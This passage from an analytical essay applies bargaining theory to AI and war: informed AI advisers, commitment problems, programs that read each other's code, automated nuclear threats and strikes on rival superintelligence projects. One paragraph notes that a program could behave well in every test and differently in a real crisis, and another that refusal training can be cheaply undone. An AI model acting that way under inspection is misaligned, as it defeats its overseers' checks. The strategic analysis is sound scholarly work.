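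This result fits the view that better information calms a crisis, but only weakly supports it. The researchers made at least six comparisons between the groups. If these were independent and used the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one looked significant by accident. With only 29 players, the experiment could also have missed real differences. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more observations and a wider range of players, including more from outside the United States.

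The experiment also tested something narrower than the argument for attack requires. It varied what players knew about the rival's AI, but no AI adviser told them about the rival's forces or plans. Because Purple's moves were fixed, the games couldn't show whether Purple would have acted differently if Green State had been well informed.

### How an informed AI can hurt the side it helps

A person deciding alone can't expect to lose by learning more, since she can ignore what she learns. But she may expect to lose if someone else responds to what she knows. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) cites work going back to 1971 on how extra information can lower a player's expected payoff by changing what opponents do.

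*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen with an AI that is accurate, loyal and able to speak privately to its own side. In the paper's example, a fact is equally likely to be A or B. A defender can guess which it is or decline to guess, while an attacker chooses left or right. The defender's payoff comes first in each cell.

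| | Attacker goes left | Attacker goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Defender guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without the AI, the defender declines to guess, because it would lose 10 half the time. The attacker can work this out, so it goes right and gets 1 instead of 0, while the defender gets 3.

Now the AI learns the fact and tells the defender. Guessing correctly is better for the defender than declining, whichever way the attacker goes. But the attacker knows that the AI exists and expects a correct guess, so it goes left and again gets 1 instead of 0. The defender ends up with 2, which is worse than it would have done without the AI, even though the AI told the truth and the defender used the information sensibly.

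If the attacker had not known about the AI, it would have gone right and the defender would have received 4. A state in this position would therefore want to keep a good adviser secret, which adds to its rival's uncertainty.

The second example is about public information. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker can launch a major attack, a minor one or none.

| What the attacker does | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
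|---|---|---|
| Launches a major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Launches a minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Stays away | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

An attacker that doesn't know which defender it faces gets 0.5 on average from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking, so it launches a minor attack. The defender then gets 2.

Suppose an AI on the defender's side knows the defender's true strength and can prove it publicly. If the defender is strong, the AI will prove it, because the attacker will then stay away and the defender will get 3. But if strong defenders always prove their strength, the attacker can infer that a silent defender is weak. The attacker then launches a major attack, and the weak defender gets −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.

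This appears to contradict Fearon's conclusion that sharing information reveals a deal, because Mattsson and colleagues leave out bargaining. In a major attack on a weak defender, the attacker gains only 3 and the defender loses far more. If the defender could instead hand over something worth 4 to each of them in return for peace, the attacker would get 4 and the weak defender −1. Both would prefer that to the attack, but the defender's average would be only 1, down from 2 when nobody knew its strength. Full information can therefore make war avoidable and still be bad for the weaker side, which gives that side good reason to resist it.

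These examples prove that an informed AI can do harm, but they don't show how often it would. That probably depends on the balance of forces. *Information Structure of Defection Decisions in a Colonel Blotto Model of Deterrence* (2026), which studies a contest over two battlefields, finds that no single distribution of information is best in every case. For two of the distributions it compares, the ratio of the defender's forces to the attacker's determines which one each side should prefer.

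In both of Mattsson and colleagues' examples, the defender would avoid the loss if its AI could bind itself in advance to say nothing. A promise of silence would not be enough, because an AI trying to help will have a reason to speak as soon as it learns something useful, and the attacker knows this.

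## Test the assumption that neither side can bind itself

A state also has little reason to trust a rival's promise if the rival will later want to break it. The argument for attacking first is strongest here, because neither better reasoning nor better information removes this commitment problem.

Better information can even bring a war closer. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that if ignorance were the only reason rational states fought, a satisfied state would always concede enough to satisfy a dissatisfied one once it knew how much that would take. In the 1930s Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted and made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. By 1939 it knew much more and stopped conceding. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, he could not see "any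 way of accommodating him". A perfect adviser would probably have told the British government this sooner.

### When striking first improves the odds

Fearon compares two such states to a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. The prospect of meeting again doesn't deter either from betrayal, because the victim would be dead and unable to punish it.

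In the earlier example, two states with even odds divided a prize of 100, and a war would have cost each of them 20. Now suppose that whichever state strikes first has better than even odds of winning.

| Chance that the side striking first wins | What striking first is worth | Splits that neither side would gain by breaking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 30–70 to 70–30 |
| 60% | 40 | 40–60 to 60–40 |
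| 65% | 45 | 45–55 to 55–45 |
| 70% | 50 | 50–50 only |
| 75% | 55 | None |

If a state has a 75 per cent chance of winning when it strikes first and a 25 per cent chance when its rival does, an equal split would still give each state 50, much better than the 30 it could expect if both attacked at once. But either could expect 55 by striking while the other kept its word. Fearon's general rule is that no split is safe once the first-strike advantage exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. Here the gap between the two chances of winning makes that advantage worth 50, and the combined costs are only 40.

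Other military advantages of attacking don't have this effect. If attacking only takes fewer resources than defending, the range of safe splits narrows but never disappears, because at even odds a strike can't be worth more than 50. Some technologies make stalemate less likely and both total victory and total defeat more likely. Fearon argues that these can even widen the range, because states that care most about survival then have more to fear from war. An adviser that reports an advantage for the attacker should therefore explain what kind it is.

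Being strong is also different from having a first-strike advantage. If one state would win 90 per cent of the time whoever struck first, war would be worth 70 to it and −10 to its rival, so neither would gain by attacking under any split that gave the stronger state at least 70. According to a summary of the theory by IGCC (2025), a research institute at the University of California, power affects who gains more from a settlement, but not how likely war is. This counts against the opportunity version of the argument, because a state that would win easily can usually get as much by negotiating, without the losses of a war.

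Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, but he finds none who thought that one side would attack whatever the diplomats agreed. They had been living at peace with the same weapons. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages worsen other causes of war by leaving less room for a deal. If the side that strikes first has a 65 per cent chance of winning, the range of splits that both sides would accept is only 10 points wide instead of 40. If each state then overestimated its odds by six points, each would demand 51, and no split would satisfy both.

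### When one side is about to lose strength

The argument from decline requires an example with more than one period. Suppose the two states must divide a prize of 100 now and another 100 later. A war now would decide who gets both prizes, but would reduce each side's payoff by 20 per period. One state would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war now, but only a 30 per cent chance in the second period.

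Fighting now gives the declining state 120 (80 per cent of 200, minus 40). If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole 100 now. Later, its stronger rival will concede no more than the state could get by fighting then, which is 10. Peace is therefore worth at most 110, so the state attacks. If its chance of winning a later war were 50 per cent, peace would be worth up to 130 and it would not fight. It has reason to attack only if that chance is below 40 per cent.

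The rival would rather prevent this war. Fighting now is worth nothing to it (20 per cent of 200, minus 40), whereas if it gave up the first prize and promised 20 of the second, it would keep 80. But once it had grown stronger, it would have no reason to hand over more than 10, and both sides know this in advance.

The rival in this example never plans to attack. Fearon argues that a declining state fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. On his reading, the 1991 Gulf War was fought to stop Iraq from controlling so much oil that it could drive hard bargains, and nobody expected Iraq to go on from Kuwait and Saudi Arabia to invade the United States. The rival doesn't have to be unusually greedy. Before 1914, Russia might have liked to promise Austria-Hungary that it would not push too hard in the Balkans. But Austria-Hungary would have given way to a stronger Russia,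 so Russia would have pushed harder whatever it had intended.

The same problem can arise when the thing in dispute would make whoever holds it stronger. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it expected him to use the islands to press for further concessions, and the Winter War followed.

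Powell shows that a large and rapid shift in power is the common cause of all these cases. A first-strike advantage can create such a shift because a state that decides to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first. If whoever strikes first has a 75 per cent chance of winning, the talking state's chance could drop at once from 75 to 25 per cent. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe the choice as striking first or letting the advantage pass to the opponent. In disputes over territory, Powell finds that the danger comes from a concession that changes the odds of winning abruptly, as handing over a mountain pass might. If each concession changes the odds only slightly, the states can keep bargaining.

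### How much a stronger rival would concede

The example assumes that the rival, once stronger, will drive the hardest possible bargain. Powell's condition for war is stricter because it depends on how much the rival could concede without doing worse than it would by fighting. In the second period the rival would expect 50 from a war (70 minus 20), so it could give up as much as 50 of the prize. Attacking first can therefore be rational under the example's assumption but fail Powell's condition.

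| Declining state's odds, now and later | Value of fighting now | Most it can get from peace if the rival drives the hardest bargain | Most it can get if the rival concedes all it can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, then 50% | 120 | 130 | 170 |
| 80%, then 30% | 120 | 110 | 150 |
| 95%, then 20% | 150 | 100 | 140 |

Fighting is better on both assumptions only in the last row. In the middle row, the state could safely wait if it were sure of getting at least 20 in the second period. One way to be sure would be to bind itself now to fight later unless it received that much. The rival would then rather concede 20 and keep 80 than fight a war worth 50 to it. Fearon makes the same point about declining states in general, so the problem is a lack of credible threats as well as of credible promises. An adviser that recommends a preventive attack should be able to say what terms it expects after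 the shift and why the state couldn't hold out for better ones.

The recommendation also depends on the adviser's forecast of later odds. If the adviser predicts 30 per cent and the true figure is 45 per cent, the state fights for 120 when peace could have brought 125. Such forecasts are hard to study even in hindsight. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that a statistical test needs a measure of what leaders expected, which observed power doesn't provide.

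The case for preventive war also depends on victory lasting, and a defeated great power may recover. Suppose victory secures the first prize, but the rival might regain its full strength in time to bargain over the second. If it does, the declining state gets 10 from the second prize instead of the 60 it expected from fighting. If the chance of recovery is above one in five, fighting is worth less than the 110 the state would get from peace, so it should keep the peace.

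The example assumes that the two states' aims conflict, because each wants the whole prize. In *Hedging for Better Bets*, the declining state doesn't know whether its interests conflict with the rising state's. It can respond with limited containment, which gives a hostile rising state less reason to pretend to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of friendly aims. In that model, even a large shift in power leads to preventive war only when the declining state knows that the rising state's goals are incompatible with its own.

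### Slowing the shift

A shift in power that would cause a war if it happened at once may be harmless if it happens slowly. Suppose two states compete for a prize of 100 in each of six periods, and a war reduces each side's payoff by 20 for every period that remains. A state with an 80 per cent chance of winning now can get 360 by fighting. If its chance is about to fall to 55 per cent and stay there, it attacks, because peace would give it at most 275, made up of 100 now and 35 in each of the other five periods.

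If the state's odds fall by five points per period instead, they still end at 55 per cent, but the state has no reason to fight. After one period a war would be worth 275, so the state loses only 85 by waiting, and the rival can make up that loss out of the first prize. If the rival pays the state 85, 75, 65, 55, 45 and then 35, the state is never worse off than if it fought. The six payments total 360, which is what a war at the start would have yielded, and the rival keeps the rest. Neither side has to trust a distant promise, because each payment only has to cover the next small loss of strength.

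The rival can also slow its own rise to avoid an attack. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) proves that shifts in power never cause war if both sides have complete information and can bargain freely over the sources of their power. In the two-period example, suppose the rival limits its forces so that the declining state's later odds fall only to 50 per cent. The rival can then offer the declining state 90 now and 30 later, which matches the 120 from fighting. The rival keeps 80, whereas war would have left it with nothing.

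States have made bargains of this kind. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets, which meant destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept France's navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. Some of these settlements harmed third parties. Russian victories over Turkey alarmed Austria in 1769, and the eventual settlement compensated Austria with part of Poland.

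States can also reduce first-strike advantages by pulling back troops or creating demilitarised zones. On 30 July 1914 the French prime minister ordered his army to withdraw ten kilometres from the German border, although General Joffre later reversed the order. The naval limits didn't last either, since Japan renounced them in 1934. An arms limit helps only if rebuilding takes long enough for the other side to notice and respond.

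Some kinds of strength are hard to trade. A state can't acquire half of its first nuclear weapon, so the smallest possible step may already be too large. Economic growth is even harder to trade, because the same money pays for both prosperity and weapons. Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its growth just to reassure its neighbours. He also finds that bargaining can fail if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one, because the rising state has less reason to make sacrifices now.

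*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues, however, that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military programmes that governments choose to start. If a rival can see such a programme, the threat of preventive war deters the state from starting it, and peace holds. If the programme might stay hidden, a state may be tempted to complete it in secret, and its rival may attack on suspicion. The argument for attacking first assumes near-complete information, but that assumption weakens the argument here, because an AI adviser that could detect every secret programme would make preventive war less necessary. An adviser that could detect only most of them might still recommend attacking over a programme that doesn't exist.

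### What nuclear retaliation does to the sums

War costs each side only 20 per period in these examples, and higher costs make a deal easier to reach. If war cost more than 30 per period in the two-period example, a state with 80 per cent odds of winning would get less than 100 in total by fighting, and peace can give it 100 in the first period alone. At a cost of 50, half the prize, even a state that was certain to win would get only 50 per period by fighting, so neither a first-strike advantage nor a decline of any size would rule out a deal.

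Losses from nuclear retaliation would be far greater than that. With losses of 500, as in the earlier example, giving up a single prize would be better than even a certain victory.

Someone who favours attack could reply that the stakes stretch far into the future, and distant gains can make almost any war look worthwhile if its losses are fixed. For example, if there are 20 prizes of 100 and war causes a single loss of 500, a state with 80 per cent odds gets 1,100 by fighting now. If its odds would later fall to 30 per cent, peace with a hard-bargaining rival is worth only 170. Powell thinks it more natural to assume that war destroys a share of everything in dispute, so the loss grows with the stakes. If a nuclear war destroyed 95 per cent of what was in dispute, fighting would be worth 80, less than the 100 that peace could provide in the first period. This calculation still excludes the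 loss of lives and cities that neither side had put in dispute.

Another reply is that a first strike might prevent the retaliation. Suppose the prize is worth 100. An attacker that disarms its rival wins the prize and loses 20, for a net gain of 80. If the strike fails, the attacker fights a nuclear war in which it has an even chance of winning the prize but loses 500 either way, for an expected net loss of 450. A state that could have half the prize in peace would then do better by striking only if its chance of disarming the rival were above about 94 per cent. A declining state that expected to get nothing from peace would need a chance of about 85 per cent, but it would still have to find nearly all of the rival's weapons.

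Powell describes another route to war, one that doesn't require a shift in power. Deterrence may work but cost so much that a state prefers to fight one war to end the need for it. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether they had a duty to start the war "at the most propitious moment". If deterrence costs 5 a year, a war that ends the need for it pays for itself after 12 years if it costs 60, and after 100 years if it costs 500.

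The argument from decline therefore holds up better under this test than the other two versions, but only if the state is strong now and about to lose much of its strength quickly, to a rival that can neither slow its rise nor make a believable offer. A war must also settle the matter for long enough, with losses well below the value of what is in dispute. The argument from fear holds up only if striking first improves the odds by more than the two sides' combined losses from war. Against a rival with a secure second-strike capability, the losses would be too great for either argument to hold. The hardest case is a shift in power that would also remove that capability, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests that a lead in advanced AI could be such a shift.

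## Ask whether AI could make promises and threats believable

AI might make a government's promises easier to believe, because a rival that can't see into a president's mind may still be able to inspect a program. The argument for attacking first leaves out this possibility. It assumes that AI advisers become nearly perfect while promises stay as hard to believe as they were in 1914. Being able to inspect programs would also make threats more believable, so it could start wars as well as prevent them.

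### How programs can cooperate by reading each other

Two states that can't trust each other and face a prisoner's dilemma only once seem bound to attack. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) found a way to avoid this when players let computer programs choose for them. It relies on von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read.

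Take the wait-or-strike table when a strike has a 90 per cent chance of disarming a waiting rival. Peace is worth 0 to each state and mutual attack −100. Striking a waiting rival is worth 8, and waiting while the rival strikes is worth −120. Now suppose each state gives a computer a program that can read the rival's program before it chooses, and both states submit this one:

*If the rival's program is identical to this one, wait. Otherwise, strike.*

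The computer compares the two texts and finds that they match, so both states wait and get 0. If one state had submitted a program that always strikes, hoping for 8, the texts would have differed. The rival's program would then have struck as well, leaving the cheat with −100. Any other program would have set off the same response, and a state whose rival strikes can't do better than −100. Neither state gains by changing its program alone, so peace is an equilibrium, although the game is played only once and no court enforces the deal. (Mutual attack is still an equilibrium too, if both submit programs that always strike.)

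Businesses already make conditional commitments. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites legal contracts and sellers who promise to match a competitor's price, so that no one has a reason to undercut. A court can enforce those promises, but Tennenholtz's programs carry out their commitments without one.

The rule of cooperating only with an exact copy is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a change as irrelevant as an added comment would make one copy stop cooperating with the other. If nuclear powers relied on this rule, an unannounced software update could start a war. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer prefer programs that run each other to see what they do, so that two programs that act alike receive the same treatment.

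*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) offers another remedy, a program that cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. It can cooperate with programs that aren't exact copies of itself, and it never cooperates with a program that defects. Two such programs will cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that each will find the proof it needs, even though each program's choice depends on what it can prove about the other.

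Whether a program needs proof to cooperate or proof to defect matters a great deal. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, matched this cautious program against a trusting one, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. They proved that the cautious program defects and the trusting one cooperates. With the payoffs above, the trusting state would get −120.

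### Proving which program will run

In Tennenholtz's game, both programs run on a shared computer. States don't have one, so each would have to prove that the code it shows is the code that will run, and that its leaders can't override the result. If a president could cancel the program's decision by telephone, the rival would learn what the state plans to do, but the state wouldn't be committed to doing it.

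Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both sides can change what their programs do without the other noticing, the possible equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, which in the example means mutual attack. Testing the rival's program without seeing its code would not be enough if the program could distinguish a test from a real crisis, because it could then behave well in every test and differently in the crisis.

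Inspectors would not have to catch every cheat, though. Suppose that if they discover a secret override in time, the rival strikes too. Cheating is worth 8 if it stays hidden and −100 if it is discovered, so it is worse than peace once the chance of discovery is above about 7 per cent. That threshold is encouragingly low, but the calculation leaves out false alarms. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state 5 per cent of the time, and each accusation sets off a strike, the state loses 6 on average.

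No state is close to any of this. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) says that programs that read each other's code have yet to find practical applications, even outside war. Governments also have good reason to hide their military software, since a rival that can read it can look for weaknesses.

### Sharing the adviser with the rival

Geist and Lohn considered a more modest kind of openness, which they call "radical transparency". A state would give its adversary the algorithm its own leaders use for advice on escalation. The adversary could then find out which of its moves would lead the algorithm to recommend an attack. In the story of the flash war, Chinese officials with a copy of the American system could have seen that it had recommended a show of force to deter an attack, and that no American strike was coming.

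Geist and Lohn call this a highly optimistic possibility and see two main risks. The adversary could provoke the state up to the point where the algorithm would recommend force. It might also try to subvert the system, for example by finding a pattern of missile launches that the algorithm would classify as harmless. They reply that a system trusted with such advice should be secure even if an enemy obtains it, because it is dangerous to assume that no enemy will. If the system meets that standard, sharing it adds little danger.

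This reply deals with subversion better than with provocation. Suppose the algorithm recommends retaliation only after an eleventh aircraft crosses the border. The rival then knows that it can send ten without triggering that recommendation, however secure the software is. The state could make the recommendation partly random so that the rival is unsure of the limit, but the algorithm would then reassure the rival less.

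A shared adviser doesn't bind anyone either, since a state advised to wait can still attack. Sharing one could therefore help when two frightened states have misread each other, but it would do little for a declining state that fears what its rival will demand in ten years. One group at the RAND workshops suggested letting an AI system run an arms-control agreement, monitoring compliance and ruling on violations without human input. There would still be no authority above the states to enforce those rulings.

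### Reassuring a rival about a decisive lead

The rising state in the argument from decline could not make its promises believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* asks whether the United States could make its own believable if AI were about to give it the power to threaten its adversaries' survival. One obstacle is that a penalty for breaking a promise might look heavy today but be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and more powerful. Another is that intentions change, because new leaders take office or because power changes the current leaders.

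A government could not prove its good intentions by spending money. Suppose domination is worth 200 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. If the restrained government pays 60 to show good faith, the aggressive one will pay 60 too, because doing so protects it from attack until it can take the 200. The rival therefore can't tell from the payment which kind of government it faces.

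A penalty that applies only if the government breaks its promise is more useful. If domination carried a penalty of 250, even an aggressive government would keep its word, so the rival would no longer need to know which kind of government it faced. But a penalty that large is hard to find. A damaged reputation probably isn't enough, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country might not need other countries' goodwill.

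*Demonstrating Restraint* goes through a range of mechanisms, from changes that the United States could begin now to devices that nobody has built.

| Mechanism | How it could reassure a rival | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules that AI developers set for their systems | The systems would refuse to help with domination | Developers can't make refusals fully reliable; anyone holding the model's files can cheaply undo the training; other systems may be secret |
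| Giving Congress more control over first strikes | A president who ignored Congress would pay a political price | The law might not cover the strike; a 2014 bill applied only to operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week |
| Keeping valuable assets, such as AI chips, in another country (escrow) | The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise | The assets may be worth too little; the United States might take them back by force |
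| Building weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack (active shields) | The weapons would be useless for a first strike | Either side might fool the sensors; the state could keep or build other weapons |
| Shutting down the state's own key assets if it strikes first (automatic degradation) | The attacker would lose, for example, the power supply to its military data centres | A rival could fake the evidence of a strike; new systems might lack the switch |

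Escrow would fail if the assets were returned on a fixed date, because an aggressive government could wait until then. Chips avoid this problem because they can stay abroad indefinitely while their owner uses them remotely. Active shields look more practical in a limited form. A missile that disables itself over a particular country needs only to detect its location, whereas one that fires only in retaliation has to determine who attacked whom.

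According to the paper, the United States is very unlikely to accept the last three mechanisms today. The paper also says that its measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive lead and wanted to abuse it, but that they have a better chance with a rival that is unsure. Suppose a rival would attack if it put the chance of being dominated above 20 per cent. It sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can give any country a decisive lead, a 60 per cent chance that this country would be the United States, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would then abuse its lead. The product is 24 per cent, so the rival attacks. Lowering its estimate of the chance of abuse from 80 to 65 per cent would prevent the attack. If the rival were certain of the American lead, that estimate would have to fall to 20 per cent.

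This is a serious reply to the argument from decline, because a promise can prevent a war without being completely believable. But the measures a government might actually adopt are the weakest ones, so they could dissuade only a rival that was already close to deciding to wait rather than attack.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

The ability to make binding promises of peace would also let a state make binding threats to attack. Carrying out a nuclear threat would be close to suicide if the rival's forces would survive to retaliate, so the rival may assume the threat is a bluff. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that automation could make such threats more believable. It compares a nuclear crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can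 no longer swerve, so the other must swerve to avoid a crash. Similarly, a computer programmed to launch under certain conditions will do so even if launching would be irrational.

Three survey experiments in Britain tested this. The scenario is set in 2030, when Russia has invaded Estonia, a member of NATO. Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain or other European countries if NATO attacks his forces in Estonia with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Putin keeps control of the weapons. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order.

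In September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one version. Those who read about the automated threat gave a higher chance, by 12.3 percentage points, that Russia would launch a nuclear attack if NATO ignored the warning. They were also more opposed to ignoring it, with 20 per cent strongly opposed, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group. Even so, 42 to 47 per cent of each group supported military action.

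In the first experiment, the description of the automated threat explicitly stated that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence when they repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people in February 2024. Participants again found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on support for military action was no longer statistically significant.

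In October 2024, 117 members of Parliament read both versions in random order. They were about nine points less willing to support military action under the automated threat, though they put the chance of a nuclear attack at about 39 per cent in both cases. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of that estimate when they couldn't reason with the machine, or may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. Because each politician saw both versions, some may also have guessed what the researchers were comparing.

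The experiments somewhat support the idea that automation makes threats more effective, but they don't show that a state would gain by automating them. Suppose a state gains 20 if its rival backs down and loses 500 in a nuclear war. With a human in charge, the rival backs down half the time, and the leader does nothing if it refuses, so the threat is worth 10 on average. An automated system launches whenever the rival refuses, so the threat would be worth more than 10 only if the rival backed down over 98 per cent of the time. The differences in the experiments are far too small to suggest an increase that large.

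An easier option is to say that the system is on but leave it off. A rival that suspects this, though, has the same reason to doubt the threat as before. In the experiments, intelligence agencies removed that doubt, but they might not be able to in a real crisis.

The case for automation is stronger when its purpose is retaliation. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz describe the Soviet Union's Dead Hand as a fundamentally defensive system. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to check for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it gave an officer in a bunker the authority to launch. An enemy could then no longer prevent retaliation by killing the leaders. If such a system reduced the chance that a disarming strike would succeed from 80 to 50 per cent, the rival would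 have reason to strike first only if it thought its chance of being attacked was above 2/3, up from 1/6.

The main objection is that the system may act on a false alarm. Colonel Stanislav Petrov judged the false Soviet warning of 1983 to be a computer error and did not report it to his superiors. An automatic system would have had no person to make that judgment. An enemy or a terrorist group might also hack the system to start a war.

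Letting a person override the machine doesn't fully solve this. Hammond and colleagues recall that an automated American missile-defence system shot down a British plane during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

Soviet leaders seem to have shared some of these worries. They considered a version of Dead Hand that would have launched without any human decision, and apparently rejected it, according to Geist and Lohn. Leaders who guard their power closely may not want a machine that can start a war without them, even if it would be useful for making threats.

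### Racing to commit first

In a game of chicken, throwing away the steering wheel works only for the first driver to do it. If both drivers do it at once, they crash. Hammond and colleagues warn that states able to bind themselves through AI could enter a "commitment race" (Daniel Kokotajlo's term), in which each side hurries to make its demand irreversible first. The two demands may be incompatible.

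In the earlier example, two states divide a prize of 100, and war is worth 30 to each. If neither binds itself, they split the prize equally. If one binds itself to accept no less than 65, the other should take the remaining 35, because fighting would bring only 30. But if both bind themselves before either sees what the other has done, their demands total 130 and they fight. Binding is the better choice unless the other side is more than 75 per cent likely to bind itself too. If each side binds itself 75 per cent of the time, the chance of war is 56 per cent.

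Neither state in this example has misjudged the other's strength or resolve, and neither gains by striking first. A settlement was available, but the states' ability to commit prevented it. Perfect advisers would not prevent this war if each side had to act before seeing the other's commitment.

Nuclear weapons make the race to commit first less tempting. If each side would lose 500 in a war, a state could demand 95 and expect an unbound rival to give in, but the gamble makes sense only if the chance that the rival has also bound itself is below 9 per cent. A government might take the gamble anyway because it is too sure that it is first. Hurrying also leaves less time to check what the machine will do, and Hammond and colleagues worry about mistaken commitments as well as incompatible ones.

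Programs that read each other could slow the race, since a program could demand 65 from an unbound rival but settle for 50 when it meets a copy of itself. They could also lock in a very unfair deal. Tennenholtz proves that a program equilibrium can produce any outcome that leaves each player no worse off than the others could force it to be. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that includes one state always waiting while its rival strikes it four times out of five. The victim gets −96 on average, which is better than the −100 it would get by resisting.

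This is why Hammond and colleagues call the ability to commit "dual-use". Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, becomes more profitable if the criminal can prove that paying will restore the files. States that control weapons through AI could similarly attach believable threats to complicated demands, which could encourage extortion and brinkmanship, in which a state deliberately runs risks to make its rival give way.

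Hammond and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in high-stakes decisions, as several nuclear powers have promised to do. But they observe that some commitments may be believable only to the extent that no human can intervene. A rule that prevents a machine from carrying out a nuclear threat by itself would therefore also prevent it from guaranteeing that its owner won't strike first. Escrow fits more easily with human control, because the leader can still break the promise but forfeits what was put in escrow.

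## Apply the tests to a rival close to much more powerful AI

The case strategists have discussed most since 2025 is a rival that may soon build superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A state that expects superintelligence to give its rival a decisive lead has to decide whether to attack the project while it still can.

Such an attack would be preventive, because the rival is not about to attack anyone. Writers on AI often call it "preemptive", which makes it sound more urgent and more lawful than it is. Karl Mueller, a RAND strategist, points out in Perry World House's volume on the AGI race that a preemptive war may be legal, while a preventive one usually isn't. Economists add to the confusion by using "preemption" in their models of technology races to mean launching a product before a competitor does.

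This is a version of the argument from decline in which AI causes the shift in power. Economic growth might take decades to change the balance between two great powers, but a sudden advance in AI might do it in a year or two. That would leave little time for the gradual concessions that can make a slower decline safe.

### When attacking an AI project could pay

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set out the logic of such an attack to argue against an American race to superintelligence. They reason from two premises held by people who want to race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, the advance would have to be too sudden for rivals to catch up, and it would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. The second premise is that governments act rationally and understand this. If both premises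 hold, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its survival and would have to stop the project before it succeeded.

A full-scale nuclear attack would be as dangerous for the attacker as letting its rival finish the project. Katzke and Futerman think a government might instead launch a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones, and hope to contain the war that followed. They think the leading state can race without a serious risk of such an attack only if its rivals haven't grasped what superintelligence means, don't know how far the project has got, or expect to win the race themselves. Good security protects the lead by stopping rivals from stealing the results, but it also gives them more reason to attack.

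The commitment problem strengthens the case for attacking first. The weaker side might welcome a rival's superintelligence if it could trust the rival's promise to respect its independence and share the wealth, but nobody could enforce that promise after the breakthrough.

Suppose domination by its rival would do a state 300 units of harm, and a nuclear war would do it 500. Suppose also that an air strike on the rival's data centres has a 70 per cent chance of stopping the project for good and a 10 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war. Covert sabotage has a 30 per cent chance of stopping the project for good and a 2 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war.

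| Chance that the project leads to domination | Wait | Sabotage | Air strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −15 | −20.5 | −54.5 |
| 20% | −60 | −52 | −68 |
| 60% | −180 | −136 | −104 |

With these invented numbers, the state should wait if it puts the chance of domination below about 11 per cent, use sabotage between 11 and 33 per cent, and order an air strike above that. Attacking an AI project can therefore be rational in principle, even at some risk of nuclear war.

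The result depends heavily on whether the air strike stops the project "for good". Bombs destroy buildings and chips, but the rival would probably still have its researchers, copies of their work and a new reason to hurry. If the strike had only a 20 per cent chance of stopping the project permanently, its value in the bottom row would be −194, which is worse than waiting.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

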